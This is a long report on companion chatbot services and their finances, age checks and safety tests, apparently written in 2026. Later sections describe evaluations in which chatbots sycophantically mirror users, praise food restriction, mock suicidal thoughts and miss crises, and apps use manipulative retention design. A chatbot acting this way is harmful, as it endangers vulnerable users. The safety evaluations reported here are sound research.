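# Character.AI and its rivals in companion chatbots: Replika, Chai, Talkie, Nomi and Meta's AI characters

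## The companies and three designs of companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, rather than use as a tool for tasks. It runs on a large language model, as ChatGPT does, and has a name, a personality and often a face. Replika, one of the oldest of these services, appeared in 2017. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

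Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, became the best-known companion chatbot. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Replika and Nomi give each user a companion of their own. Chai and Talkie, like Character.AI, offer characters that other users wrote, and Meta puts AI characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The six services differ in who writes the character, what the system stores, how people find the character and who pays.

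### Companions and assistants

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers offer for many kinds of task, are a neighbouring category. Their uses overlap a good deal with those of companion chatbots. Rauh and colleagues cite a June 2025 international survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support, many of them presumably with an assistant.

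Rauh and colleagues distinguish companion chatbots from other chatbots by their advertised purpose and by how much the user can shape the character. Companion apps advertise a friend or a "romantic partner or mentor", and let the user set the character's looks, age, gender, life story and even its "thoughts". By this definition, ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot, even for someone who opens it every night for comfort.

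A definition based on marketing may also exclude Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company calls itself an AI "entertainment platform" and doesn't mention companionship. So the definition has to cover products that people widely use as companions, however the owner describes them. But it could then include ChatGPT again. If only one in a hundred of its more than 800 million weekly users came for company, that would be more than eight million people.

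The better measure is how much of a product's use is keeping company with a character. For years Character.AI offered little else, while on ChatGPT it is one use among many. The woman in the example may have a companion in every sense that matters to her, but the product she uses is still a general-purpose assistant. That classification does not determine how safe she is, and evidence about companion apps does not automatically apply to her.

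The designs also overlap. Rauh and colleagues first planned to study only apps with a single companion, but widened their scope after finding that most self-described companion apps allow several characters.

### Single-companion apps

Replika is a product of Luka, a San Francisco company founded by Eugenia Kuyda. It allows each user only one companion. A new user answers a long survey about their mental health and what they are looking for, then shapes an animated figure in a furnished room. The user in effect writes the character, within the choices Luka supplies. The app has an elaborate memory and keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues judged that some entries seem to prime the user to raise certain topics and disclose more.

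Replika earns money from subscriptions and from an in-app currency that buys clothes, furniture and changes to the companion's appearance. Users earn a little of this currency by opening the app each day. Certain actions raise the level of the "relationship", and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". The companion appears in the background of the subscription screens and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it.

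Nomi, which the American company Glimpse AI launched in 2023, also starts with one relationship. The user describes a companion in free text and can add more with a subscription. The app includes memory, voice calls, image and video generation, and group chats with several characters. It has no levels, games or shops. Neither Nomi nor Replika has a public marketplace of characters, so people find the app first, usually in an app store, and then create a companion.

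Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, examined five companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, in November 2025. They started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that centre on simulated relationships and allow a good deal of customisation, and chose the five with the most users. For each app, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset Android phone and recorded the screen. The researcher first signed up and created a character, then used everything available without paying, and finally bought currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and wrote to the character again.

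The team then marked each instance of manipulative design, or "dark patterns", in the recordings. They defined this as any interface that steers a user's choices or information to the designer's benefit at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They separately marked human-like design, such as an app presenting its character as hungry or able to go out for coffee. The whole team annotated the first round. For later rounds, two researchers per app worked independently and then merged their notes.

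| Instances recorded | Replika | Nomi |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing, unclear, late, false or misleading | 26 | 15 |
| Choices missing, restricted, lopsided or hidden by distraction | 24 | 22 |
| Other manipulative design | 13 | 13 |
| Human-like design | 51 | 25 |

The three manipulative categories add up to 63 instances for Replika and 50 for Nomi, and nearly all of the difference is in the information category. The totals for choices are close, but the most common problem in Replika was a missing option (11 of 24), while in Nomi it was options presented unequally (14 of 22), such as a large "subscribe" button and a small cross to exit. The two apps differ more in human-like design, and much of that difference concerns the character's inner life. The annotators marked 23 places where Replika presented its character as having emotions, desires or bodily states, compared with 9 in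 Nomi.

These figures count instances, so I would not read them as scores. An app with a diary, a shop and a levelling system has more screens where instances can be found. Different pairs of annotators may also have applied different standards, and the team aimed for coverage rather than full agreement. Annotators disagreed on about 12% of the "other" instances across the five apps, twice the average rate, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulation.

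The walk-through was also short. It captures what a new user encountered in one month, and the researchers sent too few messages to test the underlying models. When they told the characters that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply", and Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel, but these are single replies. The study does establish that both apps contain a good deal of manipulative design, and that Nomi contains it without levels or a shop. Because the sample did not include Character.AI, it cannot be used to determine whether single-companion apps are worse in this respect than character libraries.

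### Character libraries

In a character library, users write characters and publish them for others. According to Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, the user writes a greeting that opens every conversation and guides the language model's replies. The user can also add a short tagline, a self-description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of the persona of up to 32,000 characters. Only 33% of the characters in the sample had a self-description and 4% a definition, so most relied mainly on a few lines of greeting and the company's model.

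Their analysis covers 2.1 million English greetings written by about a million users and collected between July 2024 and January 2025. They started from authors on the front page and followed links from user to user, a method that favours well-connected accounts. By a conservative estimate, about one character in four belonged to a fandom, meaning an existing fictional or real-life world with a following. The greetings included arranged marriages, toxic relationships and play with gender, and often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters.

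A library's users, unlike Replika's, choose from a catalogue of existing characters. The service keeps the author's text for each character and each user's chat history. Attention is very uneven. The median character in the crawl had 373 interactions, while conversations with one of the most popular characters had run to hundreds of millions of messages, according to *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A library is also harder for its owner to oversee than one house character, because users keep adding to it. Character.AI earns its money from subscriptions and, since mid-2025, from advertising in the app.

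Chai uses the same design. William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, founded the company in Cambridge, England, in 2021 and moved it to Palo Alto the next year. Users create a character by writing a name, an opening message, a personality and a backstory, and others find it by swiping through a feed. Advertising pays for free use, and Chai also sells two subscription tiers. Outside developers can submit language models to power the characters in live trials with Chai's users, for cash prizes that depend on engagement. In January 2026 Chai ended free access in some countries, which Beauchamp attributed to computing costs.

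Talkie, another library of user-made characters, belongs to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of AI models that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax builds both the app and its underlying models, as Character.AI did in its early years.

### Characters inside a social network

Meta's users don't have to look for a companion, because its characters appear in the same apps, and in much the same chat windows, as messages from friends. Meta opened AI Studio, its tool for making characters, in the United States in July 2024. Ordinary users can write a character there, and people with a following can make one that answers messages in their name. Meta has also published characters of its own.

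The companies also make money differently. Replika has to persuade users to pay for the relationship, whereas Meta already sells advertising against their other activity on its apps. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use conversations with its AI products, in most countries, to choose the posts and advertisements people see. The relevant information therefore includes the user's account, which may be many years old, as well as the character's memory of a chat.

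### Sizes that do not line up

The available figures are not enough to rank these services by size. Rauh and colleagues cite half a million downloads for Replika in April 2020, its best month up to then, but that figure is six years old and counts installations rather than users. Chai has more than 1.4 million daily users, according to a company claim in a June 2026 interview with Beauchamp. A revenue figure of $120 million for Chai also circulates, but without an accounting period. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but this company claim is about Meta's assistant and is little help in estimating how many people talk to its characters. Meta's accounts do not list the characters' earnings separately.

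User counts vary widely even for one company, Character.AI. Lee and Joseph cite a New York Times figure of more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) used the same figure in a January complaint against the company and also claimed that over 180 million people visit the site each month, though that figure probably counts visits rather than people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that Colin Adams, who became chief executive around the time of the bankruptcy, swore in October 2026 to about 12 million monthly users. Another filing in the case mentions roughly 163 million current and past users.

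The fall from 20 million to 12 million looks like a real decline, and the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s in between. However, Adams did not say when he measured the 12 million or whether he counted the same way as the previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand. His figure of 120 minutes a day for the average active user, compared with Anand's 75, is uncertain for the same reasons.

### Character.AI from a $1 billion valuation to the auction

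Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, Google's conversational system. In March 2023, investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. The company said then that users had sent its characters more than two billion messages, a billion of them in the previous month.

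In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion, by 刘's account, for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and took back both founders and some of the research staff. Under Anand, the company gradually stopped developing its own frontier models and concentrated on role-play and interactive stories. Anand conceded that it had not prioritised revenue before 2025, and put revenue at a yearly rate of just over $30 million.

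By Adams's sworn account, monthly subscription revenue then grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that August was $5.3 million, or about 44 cents for each of the 12 million monthly users. The operating loss was still $8–9 million a month, which implies costs of $13–14 million. Compute, which covers renting and running the machines behind the model, made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, compute cost about $6 million, more than the app's total revenue.

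Character.AI's monthly losses make it unlikely that litigation alone caused its failure. In its application to the court, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Adams spoke of "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers did add to the company's costs and put investors off. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reads the filings as an admission that the business was unsustainable even without the legal trouble, and the arithmetic supports him. A debtor has reasons to present its history in a certain light, but the company gave the monthly loss figures under oath.

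Character.AI filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In September 2025, Disney had ordered the company to stop using its characters without permission. On 18 September 2026, the two companies signed an agreement on transition services, which *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists among the terms of the deal. Lang (2026) reports in *Character.AI Bankruptcy* that Anand now heads technology at Disney. Disney also agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 of the staff, most of the workforce, for about $60 million a year in total pay, according to Сизов (2026) in *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI*.

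Disney also made the opening bid in the court's sale process and won what it bid for. For $20 million, it gets certain legal claims held by the company and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. It does not get the app or the users' chats.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a separate buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winner of the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the buyer's opening bid was $10 million. The price is roughly six months of revenue at the August rate. The sale covers the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure, and users'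 accounts and chat histories, except those of under-18s. State attorneys general have objected to the transfer of chats.

Little is public about the new owner. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, traces it to Octave Fund I, a venture fund under the New York firm Octave Advisors, which set it up in November 2026 for this purchase. Character.AI promises that the buyer will keep the service running and maintain its safety and privacy standards. Both deals need approval from the Delaware bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves them, Character.AI expects to close both around 31 December. If the platform sale falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, has the right to buy the platform.

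## Who uses these services and how age is checked

The sale of Character.AI's platform excludes the accounts of under-18s, which depends on the company being able to identify them. A service's terms set a minimum age, and an app store rates the app's content, which may or may not block a download. Users' real ages may match neither the minimum nor the rating. To apply age rules to its actual users, a service needs age assurance, meaning any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. Without it, a minimum age of 18 excludes only those minors who admit they are under 18.

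### Minimum ages and store ratings

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a minimum age of 18 at Replika, Chai and Nomi, based on terms of use checked in March 2026. Talkie's minimum is 16, according to the *Talkie* page in the Australian eSafety Commissioner's online guide. Character.AI accepts users from 13, or from 16 in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, under terms archived by ConductAtlas in May 2026. Meta's Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp accept users from 13, although Australian law has barred under-16s from Instagram since December 2025.

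At least three of the six services have had a store rating that differs from the age in their terms. In May 2026, Apple's App Store page *Character AI* rated the app 18+, while Google Play's *Character AI* rated it "Teen", or 13 and up. Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Talkie had disappeared from Apple's US store but stayed on Google Play. Its developer also has an app called Talkie Lab, which Apple's App Store page *Talkie Lab* rates 18+, two years above Talkie's own minimum age. Replika's store rating is lower than the age in its terms. The parents' advice site Protect Young Eyes gives its Google Play rating as "Teen", though the page is undated and may be out of date.

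These ratings had little effect in 2025 because Apple's store enforced them only on devices with parental controls switched on. In February 2026 Apple announced tighter age checks for downloading 18+ apps in Australia, so an 18+ rating may now stop teenagers there from downloading an app.

### What four companies told the Australian regulator

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI (another character library). Each company had to explain how it had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025. The questions covered age assurance, enforcement of the terms of service, safety staff, how models were chosen and trained, red-teaming, and how prompts and replies were handled.

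None of the four had robust age assurance, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. They relied on app store age ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. eSafety did not test the companies' answers, but that matters less for this finding than for others because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

eSafety also asked what happened when a company found a user below its minimum age. Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI reported that they permanently banned or suspended the account. Chai took no action.

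The three companies that reported bans did not all have the same minimum age. Nomi required users to be at least 18, while Character.AI allowed users from 13 and put a 15-year-old who gave her true age in a version with stricter filters and fewer characters. Companies can also ban only the underage users they discover, and a company that accepts any birth date presumably discovers few of those who lied.

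Replika, Talkie and Meta received no notice in this round, so the findings do not show how they compare with the four that did. eSafety cautioned that its choice of companies did not indicate how well they complied compared with others.

### How many children use them

Herbert and colleagues, working for eSafety, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. The children marked which AI apps on a list they had used and could add others. The researchers sorted the apps into assistants and companions by how their makers marketed them. Some 78% of the children had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion, including 4% who had used one in the previous four weeks.

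eSafety published some shares for single apps with its findings on the notices. Australia has about 2.5 million children of these ages, which gives the following estimates.

| | Had ever used it | Estimated number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Any companion app | 8% | 200,000 |
| Character.AI | 5% | 125,000 |
| Chai | 1% | 25,000 |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 7,500 |

The estimate for Character.AI is the most reliable because it is based on nearly a hundred children. Ordinary sampling error would put the true number between about 100,000 and 150,000. Nomi's 0.3% represents only six children in the sample, so its estimate is better given as a range of 3,000 to 17,000 than as 7,500. Chai's figure has changed since it was first published. Herbert and colleagues' full report, dated August 2026, gives 2%, or 50,000 children. A share close to 1.5%, rounded down in the earlier figure and up in the later one,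 would explain the difference.

These ranges would hold for a random sample, but the children were recruited through their parents from an online panel. Although Herbert and colleagues set quotas and weights to match the population by age, region and other traits, families who join survey panels may differ from other families in ways that quotas don't capture. A child may also hide an app from a parent who is nearby. Only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

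Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without any disability. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers, though the sample included only 96 sexually diverse teenagers. Use differed less by age, as 10% of teenagers and 6% of children aged 10 to 12 had used one.

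About 2% of all the children surveyed, equivalent to some 50,000 nationally, had used a companion app whose terms require users to be at least 18. It is unclear from the survey whether they got past an age check or the app never checked their age.

### Why a US survey found 72%

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. The survey ran in April and May 2025 with a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers. Among Australians of the same ages, the figure was 10%.

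Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of an AI companion. Robb and Mann defined AI companions for respondents as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal, such as Character.AI and Replika, but added that the term "could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions". A boy who had once talked through a bad day with ChatGPT could therefore answer yes, while Herbert and colleagues would have counted him as the user of an assistant.

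In the Australian data, about 79% of the children had used an assistant or a companion, and 54% of those had used one for personal or social purposes, such as advice, talking about feelings or just chatting. That is roughly 43% of all the children, compared with 8% in the same sample when only a list of companion apps is counted. The 43% is a generous measure because it includes children who only asked about their physical health.

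The gap between 43% and 72% is harder to explain. The countries differ, and the American sample had no children under 13. Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, that the 72% result was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, despite the survey's definition.

His own survey contains a better measure of companionship. When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 33% of the teenagers chose at least one social use, such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance, while 46% regarded them as a tool or program. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) suggests a similar level. In that later American survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026, 86% used AI, and 37% of those users, or 32% of all the children, had discussed feelings or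 personal problems with it.

About a third of young Americans have turned to some chatbot for company or support. Neither survey shows how many use Character.AI, Replika or any other companion app. If American habits resemble Australian ones, treating the 72% figure as the share who use these apps overstates the companies' audience several times over.

### A 15-year-old who claims to be 19

In the first half of 2025, a 15-year-old could have signed up for almost any of these services by giving her age as 19. Testers for Common Sense Media, working with psychiatrists from Stanford, easily got round the age gates of the apps they tried, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025).

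Character.AI's terms allowed teenagers to use the service, so they had little need to lie about their age to get in, but a false age could move them from the teenage version to the adult one. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that chat would be limited to two hours a day in the meantime, with the limit shrinking as the date approached. Teenagers kept access to videos, stories and streams with characters.

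Character.AI's new age check uses behaviour to predict which users are under 18 and moves them to the restricted version. Anyone who objects can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, and then an identity document if the selfie leaves doubt. A girl who claims to be 19 therefore has to show her face only if the system has already classed her as under 18.

PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, found in late November that the age check was running only in the United States, and only for some users. Some adults never saw a prompt, and the system wrongly classed others as minors. Teenagers wrongly classed as adults are harder to find because they have no reason to complain.

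Character.AI seems to have ended under-18 chat in Australia later than it announced. The company told eSafety that it introduced age assurance there in early 2026, and eSafety dates the end of under-18 chat to the same months, although eSafety's own guide page gives 25 November 2025. Australian minors who had claimed to be adults could probably have kept chatting until early 2026.

Chai's terms already excluded her in 2025, but the company accepted her word about her age. Chai told eSafety that it had stopped offering free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026. Subscribing requires a means of payment, which deters some teenagers but doesn't establish the user's age. eSafety's *Chai AI* also lists a free trial, which lowers the barrier. Chai may not have ended free access to protect children, since Beauchamp attributed the change to computing costs.

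Nomi asks for a name, age and gender when a user creates an account, according to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, and in 2025 entering 19 as the age would have been enough. eSafety lists age assurance among the improvements that Nomi had made or intended to make after the notice, so it is unclear whether entering 19 still works.

Replika asks for a date of birth but does not verify it, according to Hwb's *Replika*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education site. The guide is undated and may no longer be accurate. Hwb's *Character.AI* contains the same statement about Character.AI, which has since added age checks in at least some countries.

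Talkie's age check is the least clear. Apple's page for Talkie Lab lists age assurance among the app's controls. If the developer uses the term strictly, this means more than asking users to state their age. But the term covers many methods, from selfie checks to guesses based on behaviour, and the page does not specify one.

A teenager who tries Meta's AI characters probably already has a Meta account, with a birth date, contacts and years of activity. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters across its apps until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension would apply to anyone whose account gave a teenager's birth date, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction system judged to be teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

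A social network has more evidence for predicting a user's age than an app she installed yesterday, so her claim to be 19 should be least likely to succeed on Meta's apps. This is inferred from the design, not from a measured detection rate. Meta described the suspension it announced in January as temporary, so it may no longer be in force in December 2026.

There is no good count of how many children talked to Meta's characters before the suspension. In the Australian survey, 14% of respondents had used Meta AI, nearly three times the share who had used Character.AI. But Herbert and colleagues classed Meta AI as an assistant and did not ask about its characters separately.

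### Whether the ban sends teenagers elsewhere

Character.AI's ban could leave teenagers worse off if they just move to less careful services. Anand, its chief executive at the time, raised this concern.

The effect of a ban on teenagers depends on how many of them move to other services and how much worse those services are. Suppose a share *m* of the excluded teenagers moves to services that are *k* times as harmful per user, and the rest stop using companion chatbots. Total harm then rises only if *m* × *k* is greater than 1. If a quarter of them moved, the new services would have to be more than four times as harmful for the ban to increase total harm.

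The best evidence of users moving to other services comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). After the ban, its reporter found Reddit threads full of teenage users asking for alternatives, and small developers advertising to them. Many of the smaller platforms it reviewed required only a ticked box as proof of age. Dennis Colley, who launched a service called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and gave the age of his core users as "16 to 25, give or take".

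These accounts make it very likely that some teenagers moved, but they don't show what share did. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, said users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately" and the platform now has 100,000 users. He collected no ages and did not tie their arrival to the ban, so some may have been adults who disliked the filters. Even if all 100,000 had come from Character.AI, they would equal less than 1% of its 12 million monthly users. Seewa AI, another service that recruits on Reddit, had nearly 400 users in total.

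Other statements in the same article are opinions from people with a stake in the matter. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother against Character.AI, called the scramble for its former users "a race to the bottom". A developer said that stronger age checks would drive users away, which would hurt his own business. Both may be right, but neither offered traffic figures. The Bureau also cites an estimate of 46 to 91 million monthly visits from the UK to 110 companion sites, but it covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether traffic shifted after November 2025.

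Teenagers can also move without joining a new companion app. Most of them already use ChatGPT, and almost half of the Australian children who had used it had done so for at least one personal purpose. Others may stay at Character.AI and lie about their age. Before the ban, a 15-year-old who gave her real age could chat in the stricter teenage version. Now she can chat only if the company takes her for an adult, in which case she gets the adult filters. How often that happens depends on how well the age check works, which outsiders cannot judge from the company's description. A survey that asked the same teenagers the same questions before and after the ban would have measured all of these routes, but the Australian survey ran only once, about three months after the date Character.AI had announced for the ban.

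## Safeguards and how the chatbots behave in tests

How well Character.AI's adult filters protect a 15-year-old depends on what the characters write to her. A company's list of safeguards is only indirect evidence of that, because a filter can miss most of what it should catch.

In an early paper from Chai, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) described a system that fed thousands of logged conversations to each new character, ran an automatic classifier over the replies and discarded characters that looked unsafe. They measured safety by the share of words in users' conversations that were on a list of "not safe for work" terms. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. But a word count cannot detect a friendly reply that encourages someone to skip meals, because each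 word in it may be harmless.

### The layers of protection

A company can start by removing sexual, self-harm or exploitation material from its training data. In response to eSafety's notices covering July to September 2025, Character.AI and Chai said they ran classifiers over the text they used to train their own models. Nomi did no initial training and relied mostly on other companies' base models. It used a classifier only later, when human ratings adjust the model's replies. All three companies also trained on users' chats, so a harmful conversation that gets past the filter can affect later ones.

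The next check is on the user's message, or prompt, before the model answers it. Character.AI used classifiers and lists of banned keywords. A keyword list catches only the words on it, while a classifier can also recognise the same meaning in other words. Nomi had no check for self-harm or pornography on half of its models, including the one it had developed itself. Chai left 22% of its models unchecked. These are shares of models, not conversations. The published percentages fit nine models at Chai and six at Nomi, so Chai's 22% is probably two models, which may have handled many chats or very few.

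A harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful reply, so a service also needs to check the model's replies. Character.AI used classifiers for this. Chai used a reward model, which scores replies so that the system can favour the better ones. But one of Chai's models ran on a partner's servers, and the partner checked only prompts. For Nomi, eSafety's figures conflict. The main text gives the share of models without reply checks as 17% for self-harm and 33% for pornography, while the notes to the chart give 83% and 67%. The figures match only for new child sexual exploitation material, which is not yet in police or industry databases. Half of Nomi's models had no reply checks for it.

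When someone writes about suicide, the service should also refer them to a helpline or other support. Character.AI did this whenever a message matched a list of terms. Nomi did not, and argued that a well-trained model recognises distress and responds with empathy by itself. eSafety lists Chai among the services that made no referral, but Chai described a separate model that took over such conversations and gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai was introducing a new system for redirecting messages at the time, so it may have been describing that one.

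Finally, people have to review what the software flags, answer users' reports and correct the classifiers. Character.AI's 37 trust and safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. That was one staff member for every 320,000 to 540,000 of its 12 to 20 million monthly users. Staff also do red-teaming, which means trying to make the system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi |
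|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 staff |
| Checks on prompts | All models | None on 22% of models | None on 33% of models for new child exploitation material, or on 50% for self-harm and pornography |
| Checks on replies | All text, image and video models | All such models except one run by a partner | None on 50% of models for new child exploitation material; other figures conflict |
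| Red-teaming | All models | All models | Some models |
| Referral to help after a self-harm message | Yes, from a list of terms | Contradictory evidence | No |

Character.AI reported the most complete safeguards of the three, but they still had gaps. It did not ban users whose prompts referred to new child exploitation material, or report those prompts to the US clearing house for such cases. It did ban or suspend users when the model's reply contained such material. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly requested such material.

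eSafety, which did not test the answers, asked each company for the error rates of its tools but got little back. Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai rated its tools as having high, medium or low error, and Character.AI said that it used other measures. The table therefore shows which filters the companies said they had, and leaves open how much those filters caught.

### Why user reports do not rank the services

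In the same three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports of child sexual exploitation material worldwide, compared with 8 at Chai and 2 at Nomi. These counts depend on how many incidents occur, what share of them users report, and what share of those reports the company confirms. A service with a hidden report button and few moderators can have a very low count, so Chai's lower count doesn't show that it was safer.

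Character.AI also had more users, though probably not 191 times as many. Its 20 million monthly users in 2024 were about 14 times the 1.4 million daily users Chai claimed in 2026, and Chai's monthly figure must be higher than its daily one. The rest of the gap could be because Character.AI had more incidents per user, or because it was better at reporting and reviewing them. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since Chai had about a sixth as many staff and listed upgrades to its reporting system among its later improvements.

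The ratio also varies by subject. Character.AI confirmed 23 times as many self-harm reports as Chai, but only 6 times as many pornography reports. A difference in the number of users alone would produce roughly the same ratio for both. Nomi's count is even harder to compare because its users cannot share characters, so strangers cannot find and report bad ones.

### Simulated users in distress

Researchers can measure behaviour more directly by having a language model play a vulnerable user. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine such users. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an "incel", a man from an online subculture whose members blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the written profiles, and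 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users.

Each simulated user first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know the chatbot, then went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 turns each. Four scenarios matched the user's condition, and the other five, such as disclosing bank details, were the same for all users. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether each reply was harmful, given the message before it. On a sample of 250 Replika replies, GPT-5 agreed with human judgement 86.8% of the time.

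GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies as harmful. The paper's breakdown by type of user gives 14.2% for Replika, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Most of the harm came from Replika agreeing with the user. About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored the user's message. That is fine when a father talks about his daughter's hobbies, but dangerous when a woman says she will not eat tomorrow. In the four eating-disorder scenarios, between 44% and 63% of its replies were harmful, often because they praised restricting food as discipline.

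Replika had a lower overall rate of harmful replies than Character.AI, but a higher rate at the riskiest moments. When the user announced a dangerous intention and the chatbot replied with support or mirroring, the reply was harmful 72% of the time on Replika and 60% on Character.AI. When the user expressed a harmful belief, such as that they were worthless, the figures were 14% and 35%.

The Character.AI result comes from two popular characters, a boyfriend and an "arranged" girlfriend. Juneja and Lomidze deliberately avoided characters advertised as toxic, so they did not get the 35.7% by picking the worst characters. Other characters could do better or worse.

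### MIRROR-Eval

The second test focuses on suicide. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRROR-Eval, a set of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Most of the researchers work at IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, and one works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A language model played six people aged 13 to 68 at two stages, first with thoughts of suicide and then with a definite plan. At each stage, each person had ten conversations with each of eight chatbots: three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general-purpose assistants.

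GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, including treating a crisis as ordinary sadness, agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, discouraging professional help and helping with a plan. One reply can contain several.

| | Average harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 85.0% |
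| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the assistants 5.0. Grok accounted for more than half of the assistants' total, and the other three averaged about 2.7. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, so evidently neither being sold as an assistant nor recognising a crisis is enough to make a chatbot safe in one.

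The "Best Friend" and the "Therapist" did about as badly as the bully, so a character's description was a poor guide to its safety. The "Therapist" mocked one man's thoughts of suicide. When an elderly widow said she was about to end her life, Replika replied as though she were going to bed and wished her a restful night. In another conversation, a Character.AI filter interrupted only at the eighteenth turn, after long discussion of a plan, and the character carried on in the nineteenth.

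The companion apps also rarely referred users to crisis support, doing so in 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about a plan, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the assistants. These results seem inconsistent with the automatic referrals that Character.AI had described to the Australian regulator. The simulated users, who wrote partly in Singaporean English, may not have used the terms on Character.AI's list, or the referral may have appeared as a pop-up outside the text that GPT-5.4 judged.

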